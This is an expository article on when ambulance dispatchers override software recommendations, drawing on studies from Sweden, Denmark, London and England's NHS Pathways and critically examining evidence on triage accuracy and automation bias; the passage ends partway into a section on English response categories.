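# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in emergency medical dispatch

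## How software advises ambulance dispatchers and what counts as an override

Emergency medical dispatch is the work of answering calls for an ambulance, judging how urgent each one is and sending a vehicle. In many dispatch centres, software now makes recommendations for part of this work. It may propose an urgency level, mark one of several waiting patients as the sickest, or suggest which ambulance to send, and a person can usually accept or reject the recommendation. An override is an operator's decision to do something other than what the software recommended.

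Overrides are difficult to judge because neither the software nor the dispatcher is reliable. Both depend on what a caller tells them, and the caller may be frightened, speak the language badly, or not be in the room with the patient. A dispatcher who overrides the software may rescue a patient it has misclassified or may replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, while a dispatcher who follows it may let a mistake through.

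### One call, three recommendations

Suppose a man in Uppsala dials 112, the Swedish emergency number, because his mother feels faint and short of breath. Socialstyrelsen (2023), the national board of health and welfare, describes the official procedure. An operator at SOS Alarm, the publicly owned company that runs the number, determines that the call is medical. The region's dispatch service then assesses whether the mother needs an ambulance, sets her priority and chooses which ambulance to send.

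Software can first advise dispatchers on how urgent a call is. In Uppsala, the nurse who takes the call works through questions in a rule-based program. The result is priority 1A or 1B (an ambulance with lights and sirens), priority 2A or 2B (an ambulance without them), or a recommendation to refer the caller to another kind of care (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*).

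At priority 1 the mother will probably get an ambulance at once, because the centre typically keeps one in reserve for such calls. At priority 2 she may have to wait in an electronic queue, where her place among the other patients matters. Some of the 13 Swedish dispatchers interviewed for *Stewarding scarce response capacity* (Hill, Lederman and colleagues, 2026) call this queue the *väntrum*, or waiting room. It holds the medical cases below priority 1, and staff keep checking whether anyone has got worse. A program that ranks patients by risk can advise dispatchers which patient should get the next free ambulance.

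Finally, the software recommends which ambulance to send. *Structured and Standardized Emergency Call Systems from an Automation Research Perspective* (Franke, Elsenbast and Mentler, 2025) reports that the system often suggests the ambulance with the shortest distance to travel, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects it. The dispatchers in the Swedish interviews also consider the next patient, because sending the last ambulance in an area leaves that area without cover. Sometimes they must choose between a unit 30 minutes away and a nearer one that will soon be free.

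In many German centres one person does all of this. Larger centres tend to split the work between a call taker, who questions the caller and determines the code, and a dispatcher, who chooses and alerts the vehicle. The split lets an ambulance set off during the call. SOS Alarm's *112 after your call* explains to the public that colleagues can listen in and send help while the operator is still asking questions. But the dispatcher, who has to decide whether the suggested vehicle makes sense, can miss information. The software passes on a code, a priority and details such as the address, but what the call taker picked up from the caller's voice may reach the dispatcher only if the two sit close enough to talk.

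### What the operator sees

The most common form of advice is a default response. The dispatcher enters the caller's answers, and the software returns a code with a response attached. In the United States, according to the online medical reference StatPearls, local agencies decide in advance which vehicles go to each type of call and how urgently. These response profiles are nominally suggestions, but in practice they are a "floor", so dispatchers may override them by adding vehicles but not by removing any.

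An alert works differently because most calls never trigger one. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies, covers a machine-learning program in Copenhagen that alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The dispatcher can act on such an alert or carry on as before. When no alert appears, the program has made no recommendation, though a dispatcher may easily take this as reassurance.

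In the Swedish trial that Spangler and colleagues ran, the dispatcher requested a ranking by ticking boxes beside the waiting patients and pressing a button. A marker appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score, red if the program's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher could click for more detail. After conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls, the dispatcher sent the ambulance to the patient they had agreed on.

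With automatic assignment, the system selects an ambulance and alerts its crew without asking the dispatcher. Fredman and Byrsell write in *From manual routines to life-saving automation* that most priority 1A cases in Sweden are now sent out this way, directly after the call taker sets the priority, and that a step which took a dispatcher 20 to 30 seconds now takes less than two. Byrsell works for SOS Alarm and Fredman for Heartrunner, which shares its name with the volunteer responders the system alerts to cardiac arrests, so both have a stake in it. The time saved is easy to believe, but their assurance that patient safety has not suffered needs more support. SOS Alarm's annual patient-safety report, *Patientsäkerhetsberättelse 2025* (2026), lists automatic ambulance dispatch among the subjects of the company's current and planned research.

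### Scripted and criteria-based protocols

A dispatch protocol is a fixed set of questions and rules that turns a caller's answers into an urgency level. Protocols fall into two overlapping types, and the type largely determines what there is to override.

In a scripted protocol (Franke and colleagues call it "standardized"), the software supplies the exact wording of every question. Most questions can be answered yes, no, unknown or unclear. Each answer selects the next question along a decision tree, and every end point of the tree is a dispatch code. One German system has 5,564 of them. Scripted protocols are attractive because two call takers who hear the same answers should arrive at the same code, whatever their experience. Some versions let the call taker raise the resulting priority. These protocols descend from the Medical Priority Dispatch System of 1978, which has its own override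 rules.

Call takers in such a system still use judgement, but they use it earlier, when they interpret the caller's answers. If a caller is asked whether her husband is breathing normally and replies that he is making a funny noise, the call taker has to turn that into a yes or a no. That choice can determine the code without anyone overriding the software.

Criteria-based protocols guide the call taker but leave them the wording and more of the decision. *Why and when citizens call for emergency help* (Møller, Ersbøll and colleagues, 2015) describes the Danish Index for Emergency Care, which nurses and paramedics use in Copenhagen. The dispatcher first asks what is wrong and whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. If the answers suggest a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher turns to a separate guideline for coaching the caller through resuscitation. Otherwise the dispatcher chooses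 one of 38 main categories, such as chest pain or accidents, goes through its questions and assigns an urgency from A (potentially life-threatening) to E (advice or referral, with no urgency). The software suggests a default response only after the dispatcher has picked the category and urgency, and it bases the suggestion on both.

The two families differ in who works out the urgency. With a scripted protocol, the person records answers and the software determines the urgency, whereas with the Danish Index, the person determines it using criteria and the software translates it into a type of response. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists the emergency and urgent responses, which run from A1, a physician-staffed unit together with an ambulance carrying paramedics, to B3, an ambulance with emergency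 medical technicians and no siren. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher overrides the default by, for example, sending an A3 where the system proposed an A1. Settling on a different urgency is less clearly a rejection of a recommendation.

Copenhagen's local rules require dispatchers to use the Index, but they can bypass the flowchart and send help if, for example, the caller hangs up or cannot give adequate information. Of the 211,193 calls that Møller and colleagues counted between December 2011 and November 2013, 80% ended with a complete code for cause and urgency. Some of the remaining 20% must be bypasses, but the figure does not separate these from poor record-keeping. Even among fully coded calls, the most frequent category was "unclear problem", at 19%. A criteria-based system can handle such a call because the dispatcher still judges its urgency, but when a scripted tree has no branch for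 the problem, the software can't process the case and the call taker must suddenly take over. German centres cited by Franke and colleagues named language barriers, uncooperative callers and vague symptoms among the obstacles to using their protocols.

Abandoning a protocol halfway is harder to classify. Alfsen and colleagues listened to 21 recorded calls about real cardiac arrests, 13 of which the dispatcher had failed to recognise. In several of the 13, the dispatcher had dropped the cardiac-arrest questions because the caller reported breathing, was not with the patient, or was a health professional who seemed to have the situation under control. One call ended soon after a nursing-home employee described the patient as "fairly unconscious". No recommendation had yet appeared, so strictly speaking there was none to override, but the patient still lost the benefit of the protocol. The researchers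 conclude that leaving the algorithm is risky. Their sample shows how it can go wrong but not how often, because it included only real arrests and so left out calls in which the dispatcher was right to drop the questions.

### Approving an action or stopping it

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, reprints a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that describes how much a machine does before a person steps in. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. Levels 4 to 7 matter most for dispatch. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards.

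At level 5, called operator consent, the proposal takes effect only after the dispatcher approves it. "Consent" here means the dispatcher's approval, not the caller's or patient's. At level 6, called operator veto, the proposal takes effect unless the dispatcher stops it.

Operator consent and operator veto should give the same result when the dispatcher is attentive and has time to think. Their results can differ when the dispatcher is busy. Suppose the system picks an ambulance for a new case while the dispatcher is on the radio with another crew. Under operator consent, the ambulance stays where it is until somebody presses a button, so even a good recommendation is delayed. Under operator veto, the ambulance leaves, and a bad recommendation can do harm before the dispatcher has had a chance to check it.

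It seems reasonable to prefer a veto or full automation where delay is the main danger, as in a suspected cardiac arrest, and consent where context could change the answer. The dispatchers in the Swedish interviews made roughly this distinction. They liked the speed of automatic dispatch, but one named psychiatric calls, suicide and assault as cases in which somebody may need to listen first: "It's not good that it goes out automatically directly." Hill and colleagues recommend "selective automation" based on such remarks. This is a sensible reading of 13 interviews, but the interviews did not test the idea.

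A veto also works only if the dispatcher has time to notice the proposal, see what is wrong with it and decide to intervene before the deadline. The Swedish system takes under two seconds, which leaves practically no time for this. It therefore sits closer to level 7, and any correction has to come after the crew has received the alert. The system also relies on the priority that the call taker has just set. If the call taker has misjudged the urgency, the system can send the alert based on that mistake without anyone else checking it.

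Operators who must consent to an automated action can still approve it without noticing a problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents under instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction itself held incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often failed to notice, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. They were most likely to miss conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The failure rates should not be carried over to ambulance dispatch, which is a different setting, but dispatchers can also face time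 pressure and software that explains too little.

The choice of design also affects the records. Under a consent design, a dispatcher who considers a recommendation and turns it down may leave the same record as one who never saw it. Under a veto design, agreement looks the same as inattention. The rate at which a centre's staff "accept" recommendations therefore measures something different under each design.

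### Names for the errors

Overtriage means giving a case a higher urgency than the patient's condition warrants, as when an ambulance responds with its siren on to a sprained ankle. Undertriage is the opposite, as when a woman with a heart attack waits in the queue because her call was recorded as indigestion. Dispatch services accept some overtriage to avoid undertriage. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study from 2016, argues that this is justified because telephone assessment is difficult and undertriage may expose the patient to unnecessary risk. It cites undertriage of 4.8% in a Swedish study and 4.6% in a Swiss one. A Finnish register study, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (2023), found that dispatchers overestimated urgency much more often than they underestimated it.

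Such percentages depend on who judges the correct urgency and which denominator the researchers use. The Finnish study and *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) both took the ambulance crew's assessment as the standard. Dami and colleagues used a severity score on which anything above 3 justified lights and sirens. They defined overtriage as the share of lights-and-siren dispatches in which the patient scored below 4. Another study might divide the same cases by all patients and get a much smaller number.

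Three further measures describe how well a person or program identifies one condition. The examples here are the figures that Lee and colleagues report for the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases detected, and the program flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests. Specificity is the share of non-cases correctly left unflagged, and the program did not flag 97.4% of other calls. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It was 17.8%, so more than four in five alerts were false.

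The last number is much lower than the other two because cardiac arrests are rare. If 65 of 10,000 calls are about a cardiac arrest, a program with these properties flags 55 of the 65. It also flags 2.6% of the other 9,935, which adds 258 false alerts. Fewer than one in five of the 313 alerts a dispatcher sees would be real.

Experience with earlier alerts affects how people treat the next one. Dispatchers can make two kinds of error, sometimes in the same shift. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring automated advice that is right, as when a dispatcher dismisses a real alert after a run of false alarms. Automation bias, often studied in laboratory experiments, is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, when other information shows it is wrong. For example, a dispatcher might hear a patient gasping but do nothing about it because no alert has appeared.

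Compliance is the share of recommendations that operators follow. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw the program's ranking sent the ambulance to the top-ranked patient 80.9% of the time. They would have chosen many of those patients anyway, so measuring the program's influence also requires baseline agreement, which is how often operators would have made the recommended choice without seeing the recommendation. Spangler and colleagues could measure this because the program also scored the patients in the control group but hid the results from dispatchers, who picked the top-ranked patient 54.0% of the time. The ranking therefore changed the choice in about 27 of every 100 situations, which is a large effect but much smaller than the compliance rate.

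### When overrides help

Whether overriding improves on the software depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the software is right. Let *a* be the share of its errors that operators correct, and *b* the share of its right answers that they spoil. The accuracy of software and operator together is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first term represents the right recommendations that operators keep, and the second represents the wrong ones they correct. If the software is right in 90% of cases and operators correct half of its errors, then *p* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.50. In 1,000 cases, the software gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and the operators correct 50 of the 100. If they also change 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, they introduce 45 errors, and joint accuracy is 90.5%, slightly better than the software alone. If they still correct half of the software's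 errors but change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, they introduce 90 errors, and joint accuracy drops to 86%.

Overrides break even when the gains equal the losses, which happens when *b* = *a*(1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 5.6% in the example. This threshold falls quickly as the software improves. If operators still catch half of the errors, overrides break even when they spoil 12.5% of right answers with software that is 80% accurate, but only 2.6% when it is 95% accurate and about 0.5% when it is 99% accurate. A habit of overriding that helped with a mediocre program can therefore do harm with its successor. This doesn't justify removing the operator from a good system, because *a* might be higher where the remaining errors are glaring.

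In the formula, automation bias lowers *a* and under-reliance raises *b*. A measure that targets only one of these problems, such as warning staff not to trust the computer too much, may well worsen the other.

Compliance is not a substitute for either quantity. In the first version of the example, the operators override 95 recommendations in 1,000. Accuracy would be 80.5% if all 95 recommendations were right, and 99.5% if all were errors and each override produced a right answer, but compliance would be 90.5% in both cases. To estimate *a* and *b*, a centre needs to know what the software recommended, what the operator did and what was wrong with the patient, both for recommendations that operators followed and for those they overrode. Lee and colleagues ask for AI outputs, overrides and final decisions to be recorded and open to audit, which would cover the first two. Information about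 what was wrong with the patient has to come from ambulance crews and hospitals.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, a simplification that matters a great deal in this field. Suppose the operators in the example correct 50 cases of undertriage but change 60 correct answers to an urgency that is too high. The joint accuracy of operators and software is then 89%, one percentage point below the software's alone. Patients may still have been better off if enough ambulances were available that day.

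## Raising the protocol's priority: dispatchers in London, 2005–2006

The Medical Priority Dispatch System, a scripted protocol dating from 1978, makes overrides unusually easy to find in its records because a call gets a code ending in zero when a dispatcher raises its priority. London's ambulance service was using the system in 2005, and five researchers later used a year of its records to test whether the patients whose priority dispatchers had raised were sicker. They concluded that dispatchers could not reliably identify sicker patients. Supporters of strict adherence to the protocol have cited this result, but the data are too limited to support it.

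### How the system builds a code

The physician Jeff Clawson devised the system, and the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch, based in Salt Lake City, maintain it. *Determinant Codes Versus Response* (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001), an extract from the system's textbook, explains the codes using the example of a seizure. The dispatcher first chooses the complaint, which for convulsions is number 12. The caller's answers then determine one of six levels (in order, OMEGA, ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO) and a numbered sub-type within that level. The code for continuous or multiple seizures is 12-D-2.

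A small difference in what the caller can report can change the letter. According to *Dispatch Decisions and Emergency Medical Services Response*, an American study from 2025, a patient whose seizure has stopped is coded 12-A if the caller has verified breathing and 12-B if not. Diabetes, heart disease or pregnancy makes it a 12-C. A patient who is still seizing, or who isn't breathing, is a 12-D. Some codes also have a suffix for the crew or the police. Stabbings and shootings are both coded 27-D-3, but a stabbing gets an "s" and a shooting gets a "g", because responders need to keep further away from a gun.

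The software recommends a code based on the caller's answers, and the dispatcher can accept or override it. An override sets aside the protocol's conclusion while the recorded facts stay the same, so it differs from updating a code to reflect new facts. *Nine golden codes* (2023) describes such updates in the East of England, where staff can change a code by hand when more information comes in during the call.

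Each ambulance service attaches its own response to a code, either "HOT", with lights and sirens, or "COLD", without them. Clawson and Dernocoeur place the code levels on a grid, with the speed of the response on one axis and the skill of the crew on the other, and deny that the levels form a scale of severity. In *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, Scott and Clawson (2026) describe a patient of 35 or older who has chest pain, breathes normally and has no other cardiac symptom. The code is 10-C-3, and the system's generic response is a single advanced life support ambulance without sirens. If the patient is also clammy or changing colour, the code moves up to DELTA and the same kind of crew comes with sirens on.

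So a dispatcher who raises such a call from CHARLIE to DELTA mainly gets a faster response, provided that the local service assigns different responses to the two levels, which it may not. The 2001 version had 296 codes, and Clawson and Dernocoeur estimated that the average agency used only about three different responses for all of them. The current version has about 900 codes, or nearly 3,300 with suffixes, and the local list of responses determines how many of these lead to different responses for patients.

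### Who may raise a level, and who checks

According to Clawson and Dernocoeur, dispatchers may always send a higher level of response "if circumstances warrant it", but they may send a lower one only if the patient's symptoms or situation have since improved. Dispatchers can therefore correct undertriage but not overtriage, even when they are sure that a caller is exaggerating. Every mistaken override adds to the overtriage.

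In some other services, a clinician may lower the priority after a separate review. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* (2026) covers a system for patients whom a health professional has already assessed. Operators there moved priority codes up or down by one or two steps, and the software automatically raised some cases, such as those with ongoing chest pain. Patients with more urgent codes reached hospital sooner, with a median time from request to arrival of 43 minutes at the most urgent code, 55 at the next and 85 at the third.

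*Green vs Yellow*, an article in the Academies' magazine, IAED Journal, says that call takers should document their reason for an override, that the centre's quality improvement unit should review the call and that the medical director should look at it if necessary. These calls are easy to find because their codes end in zero. For example, 10-C-0 is a chest-pain call that somebody put at CHARLIE by override. The article accepts that protocols rest on probabilities, that "nothing can replace the human brain" and that an override might save a life. But it also argues that overrides should not automatically belong in a "forbidden zone", which suggests that some centres had put them there.

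Routine audits also discourage overrides. Reviewers at a centre that uses the system score a sample of calls for how closely the dispatcher kept to the script, and a centre that wants accreditation must show that its average monthly scores met a set minimum for the six months before it applies. A dispatcher can ask every question as written and still override the software's recommendation, but a cautious one could easily treat following the script and accepting the recommendation as the same thing. A dispatcher who raises a level must write a justification and face a review, while one who accepts a level that turns out too low does neither, because they followed the protocol. Nobody seems to have measured how many justified overrides this prevents, but it probably prevents some.

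### A year of London calls

Clawson, Olola and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of emergency medical dispatchers' subjective ability*, made two comparisons using one year of data from the London Ambulance Service. The first compared calls where the dispatcher accepted the software's recommendation of CHARLIE with calls the dispatcher raised from CHARLIE to DELTA. The second compared accepted DELTA calls with calls raised from DELTA to ECHO.

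If dispatchers can hear that a patient is sicker than the caller's answers suggest, calls whose priority they raised should have had worse outcomes than calls where they accepted the protocol's priority. Clawson and colleagues looked at two outcomes recorded by ambulance crews: cardiac arrest and "blue-in", the crew's decision that the patient needed urgent transport to hospital.

| Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
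|---|---|---|---|
| CHARLIE raised to DELTA | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 41.14 |
| CHARLIE raised to DELTA | Urgent transport | 0.89 | 0.34 to 2.33 |
| DELTA raised to ECHO | Cardiac arrest | 0 | 0 to 70.05 |
| DELTA raised to ECHO | Urgent transport | 1.17 | 0 to 7.12 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in raised and accepted calls, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in raised calls. None of the four differences was statistically significant. Clawson and colleagues concluded that this contradicted the belief that dispatchers can accurately perceive when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates. They said it also strengthened the case that automated, protocol-based call taking is more accurate than individual judgement.

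Neither conclusion follows, because the intervals are so wide. The narrowest is for urgent transport after a raise from CHARLIE to DELTA. If 10% of the accepted calls ended in urgent transport, that interval would correspond to a rate between about 4% and 21% among the raised calls. On these data, dispatchers could have been picking out patients twice as likely to need a fast trip to hospital, which is a valuable skill, or they could have been doing worse than chance.

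Intervals this wide come from small numbers. The study's abstract does not give the number of overrides, but the interval allows a rough estimate. In a comparison of two groups with two outcomes, the variance of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. An interval from 0.34 to 2.33 implies a variance of about 0.24. If the accepted CHARLIE calls were numerous, as they ought to be in a service of London's size, their two reciprocals are close to zero. That leaves

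1/*u* + 1/*v* ≈ 0.24

where *u* is the number of raised calls that ended in urgent transport and *v* the number that did not. Five and 24 satisfy this, and so do six and 14, or eight and nine. On that assumption, the finding about what dispatchers can perceive rests on somewhere between 17 and 30 raised calls from a whole year. A smaller comparison group would leave room for more overrides, but the number of urgent transports among them would still be small.

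The cardiac arrest result is weaker still. An odds ratio of 0 means that none of the raised calls turned out to be an arrest. But if one in 300 accepted CHARLIE calls were an arrest, and dispatchers chose well enough to triple that rate among the calls they raised, 25 raised calls would still most probably include no arrests. Arrests should be rare here because a report that the patient is unconscious and not breathing will already have triggered a higher code.

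More data would not have solved every problem with the comparison. It pooled all complaints at each level, but the same level can mean different things for different complaints. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) recommends that services consider both the complaint and the level when deciding which calls can safely wait. If London's dispatchers mostly raised calls about falls, for example, the right comparison would have been with accepted calls about falls. Dispatchers may also raise a level for reasons that crews would not record as medical findings, such as a patient being alone outdoors in winter. A successful override can also look unnecessary, because if the ambulance arrives sooner and the crew stabilises the patient, there may be no cardiac arrest and no need for sirens on the way to hospital.

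The study also provides no information on calls that dispatchers should have raised but did not. For the joint-accuracy formula, it therefore gives evidence of how good the overrides were, but not of the share of the software's errors that operators corrected. With so few overrides, that share must have been tiny unless the protocol hardly ever set a level too low.

Clawson gave the International Academies as his affiliation. *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) lists four of the five London researchers under that affiliation, and they describe themselves there as "stewards" of the system. These ties are no reason to doubt the figures, which are clearly inconclusive, but they may help to explain why a non-significant result was read as a finding in favour of the protocol.

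Sugden and Kochalski (2021), who had no such stake, went further in *An Evaluation of EMD Coding in Livingston County*, a student paper from New York State. They report that the London study found higher rates of cardiac arrest and urgent transport under the automated protocol than under overrides, but the study found no significant difference in either.

### The case for keeping to the script

The London study is weak, but that doesn't show that dispatchers are good at overriding the protocol, and there are decent reasons to hold them to it. Angelo Salvucci, a medical director for ambulance agencies in two Californian counties, gave some in HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS* (2007). He conceded that an experienced dispatcher might seem better placed to judge what a particular call needs, but argued that people have refined the protocol over many years and thousands of similar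 calls, and that strict adherence works well in aviation and elsewhere in medicine. He wanted ambulance services to use adherence as an indicator of quality. He was too generous in calling the London result "good evidence", but his argument from accumulated experience doesn't depend on it. Unless a centre tells its dispatchers about outcomes, they may handle thousands of calls without learning how most of them ended, which makes it hard to develop good intuition.

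A script can help most with cardiac arrest calls, where minutes matter and dispatchers don't need to rely on intuition. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, an English study from 2021, describes a short sequence of questions. The dispatcher asks what happened, then whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the caller says the patient is neither, the dispatcher assigns a cardiac arrest code, and the service must send its highest level of response. The Copenhagen recordings that Alfsen and colleagues studied also support using a script, because in several of the missed arrests the dispatcher had stopped asking the questions partway through.

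But that benefit comes from asking the questions, and a dispatcher who raises the level at the end has usually asked them all. Evidence that skipping questions is dangerous is therefore not evidence against overrides. Judgement can also save time. In a cluster-randomised trial from 2013, using the dispatcher's own impression alongside the Medical Priority Dispatch System script as a basis for pre-alerts reduced the time that cardiac arrest calls spent in the dispatch centre.

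Each raised call may also take an ambulance from another patient whose dispatcher kept to the recommended level. If some dispatchers raise levels freely and others never do, two people with the same symptoms get different treatment depending on who answers the phone. A service could reasonably restrict overrides on these grounds alone, even if a few of its dispatchers were very good at hearing when something was wrong.

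### Looser and stricter systems

Danish dispatchers have more freedom, and they sometimes use it to avoid naming the problem. They chose the category "unclear problem" in 11.4% of a set of 296,398 cases, compared with the 19% that Møller and colleagues found among fully coded calls in Copenhagen. Because the dispatcher still sets the urgency, an ambulance can go out quickly without an override.

At a Swiss centre with a criteria-based protocol, Dami and colleagues found that the category "undefined problem" accounted for 38% of all overtriage. Sometimes the caller was too agitated to give useful answers or was not near the patient, and sometimes the dispatcher had not asked the necessary questions. But dispatchers also used the category when they suspected something serious and wanted to send an ambulance without spending time on classification. In London, a dispatcher who suspected the same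 thing would have overridden the protocol, which would have put a zero at the end of the code and led to a review. The Swiss data do not distinguish these cases from those in which the dispatcher lacked information. In 2012 the centre replaced the category with two narrower ones, for illness and for injury "not classified elsewhere", which improved the description of cases a little.

Scripted systems also have categories for calls that fit nowhere else. Sugden and Kochalski compared 22,136 calls in Livingston County, which uses the Medical Priority Dispatch System, with what crews later recorded. Among the codes for which the county sent basic crews, four stood out because an advanced crew often ended up treating the patient. One was for general illness that fits no other description, and another was for patients of unknown status. Vague calls led to undertriage in Livingston County but overtriage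 in Switzerland, presumably because the Swiss dispatchers could act on their suspicions, while the county's codes called for a basic ambulance.

Finland has moved towards giving dispatchers less discretion. Its emergency response centres use a national system called ERICA, which leaves less room for judgement than the Danish Index does. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* compared the priorities that Finnish dispatchers and ambulance crews gave to 6,416 dispatches and found that the two matched in 72% of them. The share of cases that crews considered urgent was twice as high at priority A, the highest, as at priority B. Undertriage was low at the two lowest priorities. Overtriage was remarkably low for suspected cardiac arrests, which fits the idea that a structured system works best where a few simple questions are enough to assess the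 case.

None of this evidence directly compares loose and strict systems. The Finnish researchers describe their over- and undertriage as relatively consistent with international results, so the stricter system hasn't obviously done better or worse. A fair comparison would give the same calls to the same people under two protocols. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, a Swedish simulation from 2017, did that, though the protocols differed in more than strictness. Fifty-three staff of SOS Alarm handled calls from actors playing callers, half under the three-level Medical Index and half under RETTS-A, a new four-level prototype. An expert panel had set the correct priorities beforehand.

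Staff assigned the correct priority in 54.0% of calls with the older protocol, the Medical Index, and in 48.0% with the prototype. They identified 82.6% of the most urgent cases with the Medical Index, compared with 54.0% with the prototype, but overtriage was also higher with the Medical Index, at 37.9% compared with 28.6%. The prototype was new to the staff, which may explain part of the gap. The mix of errors differed considerably between the protocols, and about half of the priorities were wrong under both.

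### How accurate is the recommendation?

Whether a dispatcher should defer to the software depends on how often the software is right, and the evidence on that is poor. In *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, Bohm and Kurland (2018) reviewed 18 publications from a literature search up to May 2017 and rated the evidence as low to very low using GRADE, a standard method for assessing medical evidence. *‘Blue-lighting’ seizure-related needs in care homes*, an English study from 2024, cites figures for the protocol's accuracy in seizure cases, measured against the judgement of the paramedics who attended. The protocol missed more than a quarter of the seizures (sensitivity 71.4%) but rarely labelled other cases as seizures (specificity 99.0%).

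In Livingston County, the code matched the crew's impression of the problem in only 47.3% of calls, though the level of crew was right in about three quarters. The county's undertriage figure is probably too high, because its ambulance service often joined low-priority calls in neighbouring townships only because somebody had asked for advanced help. The many calls that went smoothly without that help never entered the data. For the four codes with the most undertriage, crews recorded advanced procedures in 6.4% to 21.4% of calls, but the true rates may be higher because crews did not have to log these procedures.

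A recent dispute concerns overtriage. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, evaluated the protocol in the region around Quebec City, which has about 70,000 ambulance dispatches a year. Scott and colleagues replied for the Academies that the study had a major design flaw because it grouped three different levels as "urgent". The objection has some merit, since a CHARLIE chest pain gets no siren in the generic scheme and it's odd to count it as an urgent dispatch that proved unnecessary. But the objection is weaker where several levels get the same local response. Crews in that region all have basic life support training, so the skill axis of Clawson's grid is largely irrelevant there and a code can change little besides speed.

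Scott and colleagues also object more broadly that many of a crew's decisions about treatment and transport are "independent of the patient's need as determined at dispatch". Scott and Clawson give the example of a patient who is confused during the call but fully alert when the paramedics arrive. They argue that the dispatcher recorded a real risk at the time, and that the later recovery doesn't make the code a mistake. Likewise, they argue that a fast response to chest pain with cardiac symptoms is right whether or not the crew then transports the patient urgently.

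This is a sensible way to think about risk, but it undercuts the London study, which judged overrides by whether the patient travelled to hospital with sirens. If travelling without them does not show that the protocol was wrong to send a fast ambulance, it does not show that a dispatcher was wrong to ask for one.

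## Changing the urgency after a clinical review: England and the Netherlands

In England, call handlers usually cannot overrule the software. All NHS 111 urgent-advice lines and more than half of 999 ambulance services use a scripted protocol called NHS Pathways. People without clinical training work through its questions, and only a nurse, paramedic or doctor may overrule the result. These clinicians can lower a call's priority as well as raise it, whereas the London dispatchers of 2005 could do little except raise it. Lowering a priority frees ambulances but introduces a different kind of risk.

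### Who may change a result

NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes a series of questions that starts with the most dangerous possibilities. The first questions cover consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, along with conditions that callers tend to name correctly, such as a stroke. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise the call handler chooses an area on a drawing of the body and keeps asking questions until the software reaches a "disposition", meaning a level of care and a time limit for providing it. Only trained clinicians can open a further module, which they use to check call handlers' results and take over complex calls.

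NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a letter replying to a coroner, says that call handlers must refer any complex or unclear case to a clinician, and that every service using the software must have a clinician immediately available during live calls, day and night. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout." Call handlers also learn to probe, so they still have some influence over the result through the answers they record.

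Call handlers can change an ambulance category, but only by going through the questions again. Under the national rules in NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), they may reassess a patient when somebody rings back with new information or when the control room rings the patient. Since October 2023, reassessments on calls from the control room have been allowed to lower the category as well as raise it. Clinicians must also use an approved program. In its *FOI 231034 Training Slides* (2025), the South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb) instructs them to open NHS Pathways, or a version for clinicians called PaCCS, as soon as they reach the patient.

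In England, an override is mostly a second assessment whose result replaces the first. The clinician who makes it has more freedom to reach a different answer. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) note in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* that clinicians can combine the software's guidance with their own knowledge and depart from the standard algorithm.

The weakness of clinical review is that somebody has to notice that a call is complex. A coroner wrote to NHS England about Muluembet Yohanes, who died in February 2025, having recently had neurosurgery. Some weeks earlier, NHS Pathways had given the result "speak to a clinician in a local service within 2 hours". The coroner was concerned that the software had no route for neurosurgery and did not ask whether surgeons had warned the patient about particular symptoms. NHS England declined to add neurosurgery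 because the software works from symptoms and can't include a question for every operation. The software does ask about surgery in the previous seven days, but a call can reach a result before that question comes up. It also has a separate route for patients with instructions from their hospital, and NHS England promised to review the training for that route.

This case shows that a rule reserving overrides for clinicians can help only if the relevant fact reaches them, and the call handler may not know that it is relevant. No clinician wrongly lowered the ambulance response here, and one death is not enough to estimate how often failures like this one happen.

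### Fifteen minutes to stop an ambulance

English services sort ambulance calls into four main categories. The average response should take no more than 7 minutes for Category 1 and 18 minutes for Category 2. Nine in ten patients should get a response within two hours for Category 3 and three hours for Category 4.

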